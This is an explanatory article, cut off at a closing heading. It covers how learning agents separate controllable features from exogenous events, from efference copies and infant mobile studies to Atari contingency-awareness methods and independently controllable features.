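# How learning agents come to separate what they control from the rest of the environment

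## The problem of sorting one's own effects from other events

A learning agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its later behaviour. It may be an animal, a robot arm or a program that plays a video game. Its observations mix the effects of its own actions with everything else that happens around it. A robot that watches its arm through a camera also films the people walking past. In a driving game, some pixels change because the program steered and others because another car moved. The pixels are not labelled by cause, so the agent has to work out the difference from how its observations vary with its actions.

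Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from a numerical score called a reward. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation from its sensors and a reward. Training pushes the agent towards actions that collect more reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action given what the agent has observed. A forward model predicts the next observation or state from the current one and the action. An inverse model infers the action from the observations before and after it. A controllable feature is a part of the observation, or of the learned state, whose future the agent's actions can change. Anything that evolves independently of those actions is exogenous.

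### Reafference and the efference copy

Physiologists worked on this problem well before computer scientists did. Erich von Holst came to it through a puzzle about posture, which Powers (2022) retells in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*. The accepted view was that postural reflexes correct any departure from an animal's normal posture, but fish and other animals take up other postures when they move, and their reflexes do not return them to the normal one.

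Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) proposed an answer in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* that starts by dividing sensory input into two parts. Reafference is the input that the animal's own action produces, such as the slide of the image across the retina when the eyes turn. Exafference is the input that comes from elsewhere, such as the slide of the image when the scene itself moves. The two can look identical on the retina. According to the principle, as Hoffmann (2018) explains it in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, a copy of every motor command, called an efference copy, goes to the system that predicts the command's sensory effects. The copy and the reafference cancel, and only the exafference goes on to perception.

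Let the sensory input be *s* = *r*(*a*) + *e*, where *r*(*a*) is the effect of action *a* and *e* is everything else. If the copy yields a prediction *p*(*a*), the animal perceives *s* − *p*(*a*), which equals *e* exactly when the prediction is right. The prediction becomes wrong in a known way if an experimenter rotates a fly's eyes so that its own turning shifts the image in the opposite direction from before. The input is then −*r*(*a*) + *e*, but the copy still predicts *r*(*a*), which leaves *e* − 2*r*(*a*). The fly's own movement should therefore register as a large movement of the world. The encyclopedia entry *Efference copy* describes a result of this sort from the 1950 work, in which the reflex that turns a fly with a moving scene grew stronger in the direction of the visual motion after the rotation, although the copy would normally have restrained it.

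The function *p* is a forward model, and the scheme works only for an animal that already has a good one. An agent that starts from nothing must learn what its commands do before it can subtract anything, and it must learn this from a stream that always contains *e*.

### What infants do with a mobile

Human infants face roughly this problem. *Contingency awareness*, an agent's recognition that some of what it observes depends on its own actions, became a topic of infant research with *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy* (1966), by the developmental psychologist John S. Watson. He began by imagining a creature that can experience rewards but has no behaviour that produces them. It would survive in a favourable enough environment, but it would learn nothing about how to get what it wants. Watson then looked for when real infants leave that condition.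 *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* summarises one of his studies, in which two-month-olds could set off a toy above the crib by moving their heads. They moved their heads more, and smiled and cooed at the toy. Infants in a comparison group, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, showed no comparable response.

Watson also proposed a mechanism, which he described in the interview *John S. Watson* (Markson, 2004). In his account, the infant keeps a running record of recent acts and events and estimates two conditional probabilities over a short time window. The forward probability is the chance that the mobile moves soon after a kick, and the backward probability is the chance that a kick came just before the mobile moved. Watson called these analyses of sufficiency and necessity. The two can differ a good deal: if nine kicks in ten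 move the mobile, but a draught moves it as often as the kicks do, the forward probability is 0.9 and the backward probability is 0.5. Estimating the forward probability amounts to a small forward model and estimating the backward one to a small inverse model, and later machine-learning work uses both kinds of model. Watson said there was not much empirical support for the idea that infants combine the two probabilities.

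*Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985) provides better evidence that infants detect contingency itself. Five-month-olds sat before two screens, one showing a live picture of their own legs and the other a recording of another infant's. They spent 65 percent of their looking time on the other infant. In a second group, a large bib hid the infants' legs from direct view, and the figure was 66 percent, which means that they were matching the picture to the movement they felt. Bahrick and Watson suggested that a perfect match may indicate the self and an imperfect match something outside it.

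The best-known experiment began at home, when Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied the belt of her dress to her baby son's foot and to his mobile, and saw him kick more (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021, *Making the World Behave*). The published version followed in 1969. In a recent version, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023, *Meaning from movement and stillness*) tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months, and the mobile above them, 100 times a second through four phases. First, the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter made it turn, taking care not to match the infant's movements. Next, ribbons connected one of the infant's feet to a sensor that drove the mobile, so stronger kicks turned it faster. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

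The correlation between the chosen foot and the mobile was 0.24 while the experimenter drove the mobile and 0.73 with the ribbons attached. The second figure mostly confirms that the apparatus worked, since the foot was driving the motor. The infants' behaviour is more informative. Foot movement fell by 34 percent when the experimenter started the mobile, which counts against the idea that a turning mobile excites infants into kicking. With the ribbons on, movement rose from 6.4 metres per minute in the first minute to 10.1 in each infant's most active minute. Some of this rise comes from picking the most active minute afterwards. In the last phase, the infants kept moving at 10.3 metres per minute with the mobile disconnected and still, which is harder to attribute to that selection.

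Sloan and colleagues also drew attention to the infants' pauses. Tethered infants typically moved for about three seconds and then held still for about two. An infant who never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was turning the mobile, because the infant would never see whether the mobile stopped when the kicking did.

Researchers dispute whether any of this shows that infants understand themselves as causes. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, point out that reinforcement alone can raise the rate of kicking, and that kicking after disconnection may express frustration. The dispute depends largely on whether infants specifically move the connected limb. Rovee-Collier's group found that they do, but Bednarski and colleagues cite a later study in which the extra kicking after disconnection was not limited to that leg. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin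 and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, write that the effect seems less robust in laboratories than in homes.

Computer simulations suggest that infants could move more in the mobile paradigm without having a causal model. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) reproduces the preference for the connected limb with a neural network that predicts the outcomes of its actions. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues had already obtained the rise in movement from an artificial agent with no causal model, as *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* notes. The burst of activity after disconnection may better distinguish learners that have a causal model from those that don't. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, reproduce this burst with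 a model that tests causal hypotheses, and report that alternative models fail under some simulated conditions. Infants of this age probably do detect the contingency, but it is much less clear what they represent when they do. The same caution applies to machines, because an agent can get better at producing a reward without representing what it controls.

### A corridor, a car and three tests

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right. A wall at each end stops it, so going left in cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. On a loop of road beside the corridor, a car moves forward one place with probability one half at each step and otherwise stands still, whatever the agent does. The agent observes two numbers, its own cell and the car's place. Suppose first that the agent chooses among its three actions at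 random, with equal probability.

Three tests can show which of the two numbers the agent controls. The first checks whether knowing the action improves the prediction of a number's next value. The second checks whether a model can infer the action from the change in the number. The third is an intervention, in which someone chooses the action by a throw of dice and checks whether the number's later values differ depending on the action. Because the dice set the action independently of everything else, later changes can be attributed to it.

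| Test | Agent's cell, in cells 2 to 4 | Agent's cell, at the left wall | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of predicting the next value, without and then with the action | 1/3, then 1 | 2/3, then 1 | 1/2, then 1/2 |
| Chance of naming the action from the change (a blind guess gives 1/3) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Result of setting the action by dice | Three actions, three outcomes | "Right" differs; "left" and "stay" agree | No difference |

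All three tests label the agent's cell controllable and the car exogenous. Knowing the action removes no uncertainty about the car. In a middle cell, it removes 1.58 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will be next, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At the wall it removes only 0.92 bits, because "left" and "stay" both leave the agent in place. Even a better model couldn't tell these two actions apart there, since the observations are the same. An agent that stood in cell 1 and used only those two actions would get no evidence that it controls its position.

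The tests agree because the actions were random from the start. Suppose instead that the car moves only when a traffic light the agent cannot see is green, which happens at random half the time. A person who can see the light collects the data, pressing "right" on green and "stay" on red. The agent soon reaches cell 5 and remains there, because "right" and "stay" have the same result at that wall. Its cell then never changes, so knowing the action does not help to predict the cell, and the action cannot be inferred from it. The car moves exactly when the person presses "right". Knowing the action therefore raises the accuracy of predicting the car's movement from 50% to 100%, and the action can always be inferred from that movement. As a result, the first two tests wrongly label the car as controllable and the agent's own position as exogenous.

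The light is a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes an action and an observation vary together without either causing the other. Choosing the actions by throwing dice removes the light's influence on them. The car then moves on half the time after each of the three actions, and the agent's cell responds again. Formal tests that randomise actions build on this, though real systems cannot always act at random long enough to get a clear answer.

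### Two boundaries

Several parts of a training setup affect which labels an agent ends up with, and most of them are unrelated to how sophisticated the learning method is.

- The action channel fixes what can count as a cause. If the "right" button also worked the car's accelerator, the car would become a controllable feature without looking any different.
- Sensors matter because they can expose a confounder. With the traffic light in view, a forward model could predict the car from the light, and the action would add nothing.
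- The data-collecting policy decides which comparisons the data contain. The person at the buttons never pressed "left", and no amount of further training on her record would make up for that.
- The objective determines what is worth representing. A forward model that must predict the whole next observation has to account for the car. An inverse model trained on random actions can ignore it, which is why researchers have used inverse models with attention to find the player's character in Atari games.
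- The architecture limits which dependencies a network can express. If a button affected the car three steps later, a network that compares only neighbouring observations would miss the connection.
- Resets return the agent to a starting state between episodes. Frequent resets to random cells would have put some informative steps into the person's data. But a reset also moves the agent without any action, and a model that mistakes it for an ordinary step will learn something false.

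The training setup fixes the *designed boundary* between agent and environment by specifying which signals count as actions, observations and reward. In the corridor, these are three buttons, two numbers and whatever reward the designer adds. The *learned boundary* is the division that the agent's own representation makes between what is controlled and what is not. When the person took over the buttons, the designed boundary stayed the same, but a model trained on her data would put the car on the controlled side of its learned boundary and the agent's own position on the uncontrolled side. For the infants, the ribbons and motor set up a designed boundary, and the dispute over their kicking is about whether a learned boundary came to match it.

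Designers usually keep the boundary between an agent's actions and its observations fixed. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that it could shift as the agent's control and understanding grow. In either case, a designer can find this boundary by reading the code, but finding the boundary the agent has learned takes experiments on the trained agent, such as moving the car in its observations and checking whether its estimate of its own action changes.

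## Finding the player's character in Atari games

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. Researchers use a simulator of it, the Arcade Learning Environment, to test whether one learning method works on many different games. The agent receives the screen as an array of coloured pixels, chooses a joystick position and whether to press the fire button, and collects points as its reward. Nothing on the screen marks the player's character. In Freeway, for example, the player moves a chicken across a road full of traffic. This resembles the corridor where the agent moved beside a car, but the agent now has to find the chicken among 33,600 pixels instead of observing two numbers.

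### Contingent regions

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, applied the psychological concept of contingency awareness to Atari games. They defined the contingent regions of a screen as the pixels whose next colour depends on the agent's next action. Let *o*ᵃ(*x*, *y*) be the next colour of the pixel at (*x*, *y*) if the agent now chooses action *a*. The pixel belongs to the contingent regions if *o*ᵃ(*x*, *y*) ≠ *o*ᵇ(*x*, *y*) for some actions *a* and *b*.

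The direct way to find what the player controls is to try every action from the same moment of a game. This is possible because the simulator can save and reload the game. Only the action changes, so any difference in what follows comes from the action. Bellemare and colleagues used this method to label whether the player controls each block of five by five pixels, and trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the colours around each block. Creating the labels requires the ability to reload a saved moment, which a robot in a real room does not have, but the trained classifier works without it.

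Across 51 games, the classifier was correct about 96.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it worked well, because most of a typical screen is not contingent. Only 39.6% of the area it marked was truly contingent (its precision), and it found 57.3% of the contingent area (its recall). Bellemare and colleagues attributed these low figures to the coarse blocks, but they reported that the classifier found the region around the player's character in every game that had one. They tracked that region from screen to screen and gave its location to a standard learning agent as an extra input. On 46 games not used for tuning, the location significantly improved the agent's score in 17 and worsened it in 7. With a second set of basic inputs, the figures were 22 and 6. Games with a scrolling or first-person view rarely benefited, because the agent's movement changes most of the screen.

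Another version that was tested never reloads the game. It learns how likely each pixel is to change colour after each action, and marks the pixels for which these predictions differ between actions by more than a threshold. Precision fell to 21.7% and recall to 35.6%. No single threshold suited every game. Space Invaders worked best with 0.1, while Beam Rider needed 10.

The definition covers only the next screen. A bullet is contingent when pressing "fire" makes it appear. Once it is flying straight, no action changes its path, so it is no longer in a contingent region, even though the agent fired it.

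### Curiosity and the inverse model

An agent that trains an inverse model doesn't need the simulator's labels, because the action it took is always available as the label.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used an inverse model to build a reward for curiosity. Their network compresses each screen into a list of features, and the inverse model must infer the agent's action from the features of two successive screens alone. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The agent's reward is proportional to the squared error of this prediction, so the agent seeks situations where it cannot yet predict the effects of its actions. If the forward model predicted pixels instead, leaves moving in a breeze would keep producing rewards, because their movement never becomes predictable. The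 leaves do not help the inverse model infer the action, so training does not push the network to include them in the features. An agent trained on this reward alone, with no points from the game, crossed a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the inverse model. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran curious agents on 48 Atari games and compared inverse-model features with features from a network left at its random starting values. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games with inverse-model features and in 70% with random features. The inverse-model features did better than the random ones in only 55% of the games. A curious agent's good score on these games is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found what it controls. The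 inverse-model features did appear to transfer better than the random ones to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

Burda and colleagues also pointed out that the inverse model may miss things that affect the agent but are outside its control, such as a vehicle with another driver. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover these as well as what the agent controls, but the model learns only what helps to infer the agent's action, and the other vehicle may not help. A second problem arises when the agent causes the noise. If it can change the channel on a television that shows random pictures, the change of picture reveals the action but the next picture stays unpredictable, so the agent can reward itself indefinitely by changing the channel.

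### The attentive dynamics model

The features of Pathak and colleagues do not indicate where on the screen the controlled object is. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an inverse model that does, which they called the attentive dynamics model. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns each screen into a grid of nine by nine cells, with a list of features for each cell.
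2. For each cell (*i*, *j*), a small network takes the current features and their change since the previous screen. It produces a score for every possible action, and *u*(*i*, *j*) stands for this list of scores.
3. A second small network takes only the cell's current features and produces one number, which estimates how useful the cell is for inferring the action. A function called sparsemax converts the 81 numbers into weights α(*i*, *j*) that add up to 1. The more common softmax function also does this, but it leaves every weight above zero, and sparsemax sets the low ones to exactly zero. The weights form the attention mask.
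4. The model adds up the cells' scores in proportion to their weights and turns the total into a probability for each action: *p* = softmax(Σ α(*i*, *j*) *u*(*i*, *j*)).

Training raises the probability of the action that the agent took. Freeway has three actions: "up", "down" and "do nothing". Suppose the agent took "up", the chicken's cell gives "up" a score of 3 and the other two actions 0, and every other cell gives all three actions 0. If the mask puts all its weight on the chicken, the probability of "up" is 0.91. If it spreads the weight evenly over the 81 cells, the chicken contributes only 3/81 to the score for "up", and the probability is 0.34, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. The model therefore learns to put the weight on the chicken without being given the chicken's position.

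Choi and colleagues added further terms to the training objective to address two difficulties. The first is that sometimes no part of the screen reveals the action. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, button presses have no effect while the player's character is in the middle of a jump. The model could then become confident about an arbitrary cell. The first added term rewards the mask for having high entropy, which pushes it to spread its weight evenly across the cells when the action cannot be inferred.

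The mask may also start in the wrong place, or be wrong when the agent enters a new room. A cell with zero weight contributes nothing to the prediction, so the main objective does not improve its scores, and without good scores it is unlikely to gain weight. The second extra term addresses this by training every cell to predict the action on its own, regardless of the mask.

These terms matter most when the agent's behaviour is monotonous. Early in training on Freeway, the agent mostly pressed "up", so the model could predict "up" correctly whichever part of the screen it attended to. When Choi and colleagues trained variants of the model on the same recorded play, the extra terms clearly helped the model find the chicken in Freeway but made little difference on Montezuma's Revenge.

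Choi and colleagues checked the predicted locations against the true ones, which they read from the game's memory. In the four games they analysed, the prediction was typically one or two cells from the true location on the nine-by-nine grid. The error rose when the agent reached the second room of Montezuma's Revenge, but soon fell again.

### From a location to an exploration bonus

Montezuma's Revenge gives so few points that an agent acting at random rarely earns any. Choi and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for going to new places. The bonus is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to the current situation, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A situation consists of the cell with the highest attention weight, the room, and the points collected in the current game. A separate procedure identifies the room by grouping screens that look alike. The points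 are included because they can change what is worth doing. Once the agent has picked up the key in the first room and earned 100 points, its old positions in that room count as new, so it has a reason to walk back through them to the door.

The learned mask provides only the character's position. The designers decided that new positions are valuable and that rooms and points should count as well.

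The table gives the 2018 results for A2C, a standard learning algorithm, alone and with three versions of the bonus. Each figure is the agent's best average score over 40 consecutive games within 100 million steps, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Game | A2C alone | Bonus without location | Full method | Location and room from game memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
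| Frostbite | 1,099 | 941 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| Hero | 34,352 | 34,046 | 36,827 | 36,765 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 9 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,458 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Qbert | 19,620 | 21,587 | 23,962 | 24,422 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,056 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Venture | 0 | 77 | 204 | 1,100 |

Montezuma's Revenge provides the best evidence that finding the character matters. The full method raised the score from 13 to 6,635, but the score stayed near zero when the bonus left out the character's location and counted only rooms and points. When Choi and colleagues replaced the learned location with random coordinates, the score was about as low as with no location. Using the true location from game memory gave 6,600, so the learned location's errors of one or two cells apparently did not lower the score in this game.

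In Freeway, the score rose from 7.2 to 34.0, but the agent also reached 34.0 without any location, so the improvement doesn't depend on finding the chicken. The improvement in Private Eye doesn't depend on finding the character either, and the agent would have scored far higher with the true location and room than with the learned ones. The rooms in that game look alike, which made them hard to group and may explain some of the shortfall. In Venture, the full method scored 204 and a version that left out the points scored 1,374, which is a reason to be cautious about small samples and design choices.

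With a stronger learning algorithm, PPO, and five times as many steps, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge reached 11,618. In these runs the simulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one fixed sequence of actions. PPO without the bonus scored 29 in Choi and colleagues' runs and 1,797 in another group's. Choi and colleagues could then claim a record for agents that had no human demonstrations and no access to the game's memory, though they acknowledged that random network distillation, a method published at about the same time, performed similarly. That method rewards the agent for unfamiliar screens and doesn't locate the character, so a high score on this game does not require contingency awareness.

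Later systems beat the 2018 record. *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) lists two systems from 2020, Never Give Up and Agent57, among those that later set the standard on Atari, and treats Never Give Up as the state of the art in exploration. Never Give Up still rewards the agent for new controlled states within one game, using an inverse model, and adds a reward for novelty over the whole of training, using random network distillation.

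### What the mask marks

The attention mask marks the parts of the screen that reveal the action, whereas the contingent regions are the parts that the action changes. The method works because the two often overlap, but the mask can include parts that the action doesn't change and miss parts that it does.

The mask can leave out things that the agent affects. If the character pushes a box to the left, both the character and the box move, and the model can infer the action from either movement alone. Because the weights must add up to 1 and sparsemax tends to concentrate them on a few cells, training doesn't push the model to mark the box once it has found the character. The model also misses delayed effects, and a later section gives a proof that single-step inverse models can miss part of what an agent controls.

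The mask can also include things that the agent does not affect. Choi and colleagues trained their model on the agent's own play, in which the actions depend on what is on the screen. If the agent always jumps when a skull comes near, the model can predict the jump from the skull's position, so it could learn to attend to the skull. This is the same problem as the traffic light in the corridor, except that the common cause is visible on the screen.

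These errors may do little harm to a visit count, which requires only one character's rough position. They matter more if someone reads the mask as a map of everything the agent controls.

### Mega-Reward and latent control

In *Mega-Reward*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to include the slower effects. They called the immediate effect of an action direct control, and an effect that passes through other objects latent control. In Breakout, the player moves a bat that deflects a ball, so the player has direct control of the bat and latent control of the ball. The agent is rewarded for increasing its control over the screen.

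The method divides the screen into four by four cells and uses the attentive dynamics model to estimate direct control. A second network, the relational transition model, predicts what each cell will contain from all the cells of the previous screen. It also has an attention mask, which gives a weight *w*(*i*, *k*) for how much the prediction of cell *i* relies on the earlier cell *k*. Song and colleagues then compute the total control *g* of each cell at time *t* from the values one step earlier:

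*g*ₜ(*i*) = αₜ(*i*) + ρ Σₖ *w*ₜ(*i*, *k*) *g*ₜ₋₁(*k*), with ρ = 0.99.

The first term is direct control, and the second is control passed on from the cells that influenced this one. If the bat's cell has a control value of 1 when the ball bounces off the bat, and the prediction of the ball's next cell depends entirely on the bat's cell, the ball's cell gets a value of 0.99. The reward at each step is the increase in *g* summed over the whole screen, so the agent is rewarded for hitting the ball. Nobody has to specify in advance how long an effect will take, because the method passes control along one step at a time.

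Song and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games with this reward alone, and used the games' points only to measure the results. In 13 of the games, Mega-Reward scored higher than all six other rewards they tested. One of the six was a version with direct control only, which Mega-Reward beat in 15 games. In Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, the version with direct control only lost by 17.6 points on average and the full version by 3.3. These results are fairly good evidence that latent control adds something. The title's claim of "human-level" play is less well supported, since the agent clearly beat professional players in 7 games, came close in 2, and fell short in the other 9.

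By contrast, direct control supplied most of the benefit in an experiment on ignoring noise. Song and colleagues added noise to the screen of Montezuma's Revenge and tested random network distillation, which noise disrupts. It scored 313 on its own and 7,934 when a mask based on *g* hid the parts of the screen that the agent did not control. A mask from the attentive dynamics model alone, which captures direct control, gave 7,138.

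Mega-Reward also has the weaknesses of the models it is built on. The weights *w* measure how useful one cell is for predicting another, and a cell can help predict another without influencing it. Song and colleagues report that the method fails in games where the screen flashes for a few seconds after the character dies. Dying then appears to give the agent control over everything, so the agent learns to kill itself. The method also fails when the agent can move the camera, as in Pitfall, because every cell then appears to be under direct control.

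### Blame and the Controlled Effects Network

Corcoll and colleagues returned to the pushed box. The definition of contingent regions includes it but is too broad. A box beside the character counts as controllable even when the character stands still, because some other action would have moved it. An agent rewarded for this kind of control would get the reward for almost every action. Comparing each action with "do nothing" does not solve the problem, because doing nothing can have effects too. For example, a character that stands still beside a bomb loses health, but the comparison would not attribute that loss to standing still.

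They took their alternative from research on how people assign blame, which suggests that people compare what happened with what would normally have happened. In their version, the normal change is the average over all the actions that the agent could have taken:

controlled effect = change after the chosen action − average change over all actions.

Suppose that the agent has five actions, and only one of them pushes the box, by one place. The box moves 0.2 places on average, so the push has a controlled effect of 0.8 and each of the other four actions has an effect of −0.2. The −0.2 is an artifact of using the average. Corcoll and colleagues used the most common change instead when they computed the correct answers for Montezuma's Revenge by reloading the game. In this example, that would give exactly zero for the other four actions.

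An agent cannot normally try every action from the same moment, so the Controlled Effects Network learns an approximation. It is a forward model with two branches. The normal branch receives only the screen and outputs a change *n*. The controlled branch also receives the action and outputs a change *c*. With Δ for the change that really follows, training minimises

(*c* + *n* − Δ)² + κ(*n* − Δ)².

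The first term trains the two branches to predict the change together. The second, with a small weight κ, trains the normal branch to predict as much as it can alone. At the minimum, *n* is the average change given the screen, and *c* is how much knowing the action shifts that average. Random movement therefore doesn't contribute to *c*. For example, the car beside the corridor moves half the time after any action, so *n* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.

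Corcoll and colleagues tested the network on Montezuma's Revenge and three small grid games. In Spiders, a spider moves at random near the character. In Clusters, the character pushes coloured boxes, and in Lights it presses buttons that switch on distant lights. The researchers checked whether a classifier could tell how an object had changed, first from only the pixels that a mask let through, and then from the features inside a network. The scores combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

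| Game and object | Controlled effects: mask | Attentive dynamics: mask | Controlled effects: features | Inverse model: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders, character | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Clusters, character | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Clusters, boxes | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Lights, lights | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, character | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

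The attentive dynamics model did badly here even though it predicted the action correctly about 88% of the time, so predicting the action well is not enough to produce a good mask. However, the comparison puts that model at a disadvantage because its mask marks coarse patches. A mask that is one cell away from the character barely changes a visit count, but it may hide the character completely from the classifier. Comparing the features is fairer, and the advantage there is smaller. An ordinary inverse model retained information about the distant lights almost perfectly, perhaps because a light coming on shows that the character has just stepped onto the button.

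Corcoll and colleagues also replaced the inverse model in part of Never Give Up's exploration bonus with their own network. In an empty grid, the agent with the inverse model stayed close to walls and corners, where the action is hard to infer, as it was at the ends of the corridor. The agent with the new network spread its visits more evenly. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021) reports a maximum score of 5 with the new network and 1 with the inverse model in a version of Clusters with very few rewards. Mohamed explains that the inverse model represents all the boxes alike, so the bonus for moving boxes runs out after the first one. One research group ran both sets of experiments, using two small grid games, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would carry over to a game as large as Montezuma's Revenge.

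The network's results also depend on how the actions in its training data were chosen. Its normal branch learns the average effect of those actions rather than the average over all possible actions. If an agent in the middle of the corridor goes right 95% of the time and left otherwise, the average movement is 0.9 cells to the right. A step to the right then has a controlled effect of only 0.1, even though the agent controls its position completely. Corcoll and colleagues note that the method needs varied data, ideally from random actions. They used random actions to test the masks, but in the exploration experiments the network learned from the agent's own increasingly regular behaviour.

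## Learning one controllable factor at a time

The Atari methods estimate which parts of the screen an agent controls, but they do not divide what it controls into separate quantities. A character's horizontal and vertical positions may be mixed in the same features, even though the agent can change one without the other.

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Independently Controllable Features* that an agent could separate factors of variation by acting. These factors are the underlying quantities that make one observation differ from another, such as an object's position or colour. They hypothesised that some factors are independently controllable, meaning that for each one there is a policy that changes it and leaves the others nearly unchanged. A good feature is then one that has such a policy. Since the agent doesn't know the factors in advance, it has to learn the features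 and the policies together.

### The selectivity objective

The method builds on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress an observation and restore it. The encoder *f* turns an observation *s* into *K* numbers, the features *f*₁(*s*) to *f*ₖ(*s*), and the decoder *g* tries to rebuild *s* from them. Each feature *f*ₖ has its own policy πₖ, and πₖ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that this policy takes action *a* after observing *s*. If *s*′ is the next observation, the selectivity of feature *k* is

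sel(*s*, *a*, *k*) = E[ |*f*ₖ(*s*′) − *f*ₖ(*s*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*s*′) − *f*ⱼ(*s*)| ].

The numerator is the change in feature *k*, and the denominator is the sum of the changes in all the features. E is the average over the observations that can follow *s* and *a*. The result is 1 if only feature *k* changes and 0 if only other features change.

For example, suppose a square moves on a grid and the two features are its coordinates *x* and *y*. A policy that always goes right changes *x* by 1 and *y* by 0, so the selectivity of *x* is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. A policy that always moves diagonally, right and up, changes both by 1, so the selectivity of *x* is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A policy that goes right 80% of the time and diagonally otherwise averages 0.9 and can raise this to 1 by dropping the diagonal move.

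The encoder could also have stored the sum *x* + *y* and the difference *x* − *y*, which describe the position equally well. The scores then swap:

| Action | Changes in *x* and *y* | Highest selectivity | Changes in *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Right and up | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 2 and 0 | 1 |

An agent with four straight moves should therefore learn *x* and *y*, and an agent with four diagonal moves should learn *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. The available actions are part of the designed boundary, and they also determine how the learned representation divides up what the agent controls.

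Training minimises

E[½‖*s* − *g*(*f*(*s*))‖²] − λ Σₖ E[Σₐ πₖ(*a* | *s*) sel(*s*, *a*, *k*)],

where both averages are over observations *s*. The first term is the reconstruction error, half the squared difference between the observation and the decoder's copy of it. The second is the selectivity that each policy achieves for its own feature, and λ sets how much it counts. This is the version in *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer paper by the same group, while Bengio and colleagues had used the logarithm of the selectivity. The policies learn by reinforcement with selectivity as their reward, and the encoder adjusts at the same time to make its features easier to change one by one.

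Each term makes up for a weakness of the other. Reconstruction alone does not separate the factors, because a decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the features. For example, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* would give the same error as *x* and *y*. The selectivity term does not reward the encoder for keeping information about things the agent cannot change, such as the position of a wall, so the reconstruction term is needed to keep this information in the features.

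### What the gridworlds recovered

In the first experiment, the agent saw a 2 × 2 square on a grid of 12 × 12 pixels and could move it up, down, left or right. The experiment used a directed version of selectivity, which rewards a policy only for increasing its feature, so moving left and moving right needed separate features. Of the four features the agent learned, two tracked the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, and each feature's policy learned to move the square in one direction. An autoencoder without the selectivity term reconstructed the image properly but did not separate the coordinates. The method still worked when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones, but it needed a smaller learning rate.

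Bengio and colleagues then added a diagonal move, a duplicate of "down" and two actions that changed the square's colour. Each policy again learned to use one specific action, except the policy for moving down, which could use either of the two "down" actions.

*Independently Controllable Factors* also tested selectivity without reconstruction. Two handwritten digits shared a grid, and the agent had four moves for each. The features recovered all four coordinates almost linearly, but training took longer than with reconstruction. The agent controlled everything that varied in this grid, so reconstruction may still be needed elsewhere.

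These results support the hypothesis only in very simple worlds, and the evidence consists mostly of plots of the features against the true coordinates. The group also pointed out that when features are numbered in advance, it is unclear which object feature 3 should describe if the number of objects varies from scene to scene. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, replaced the numbers with learned vectors, each standing for a change that a policy is meant to produce. They reported that training was unstable and that the network often learned fewer kinds of change than it should have. They also suspected that the independence requirement was too strict.

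Another difficulty is that selectivity includes changes that would have happened anyway, because it compares the observation before an action with the one after it. In the corridor from the first section, if the agent stays in its cell and the car beside it moves, the car's feature has a selectivity of 1. Both 2017 papers avoid this by using objects that move only when the agent moves them, and *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the method cannot account for other agents or for a world that changes by itself.

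### Comparing an action with doing nothing

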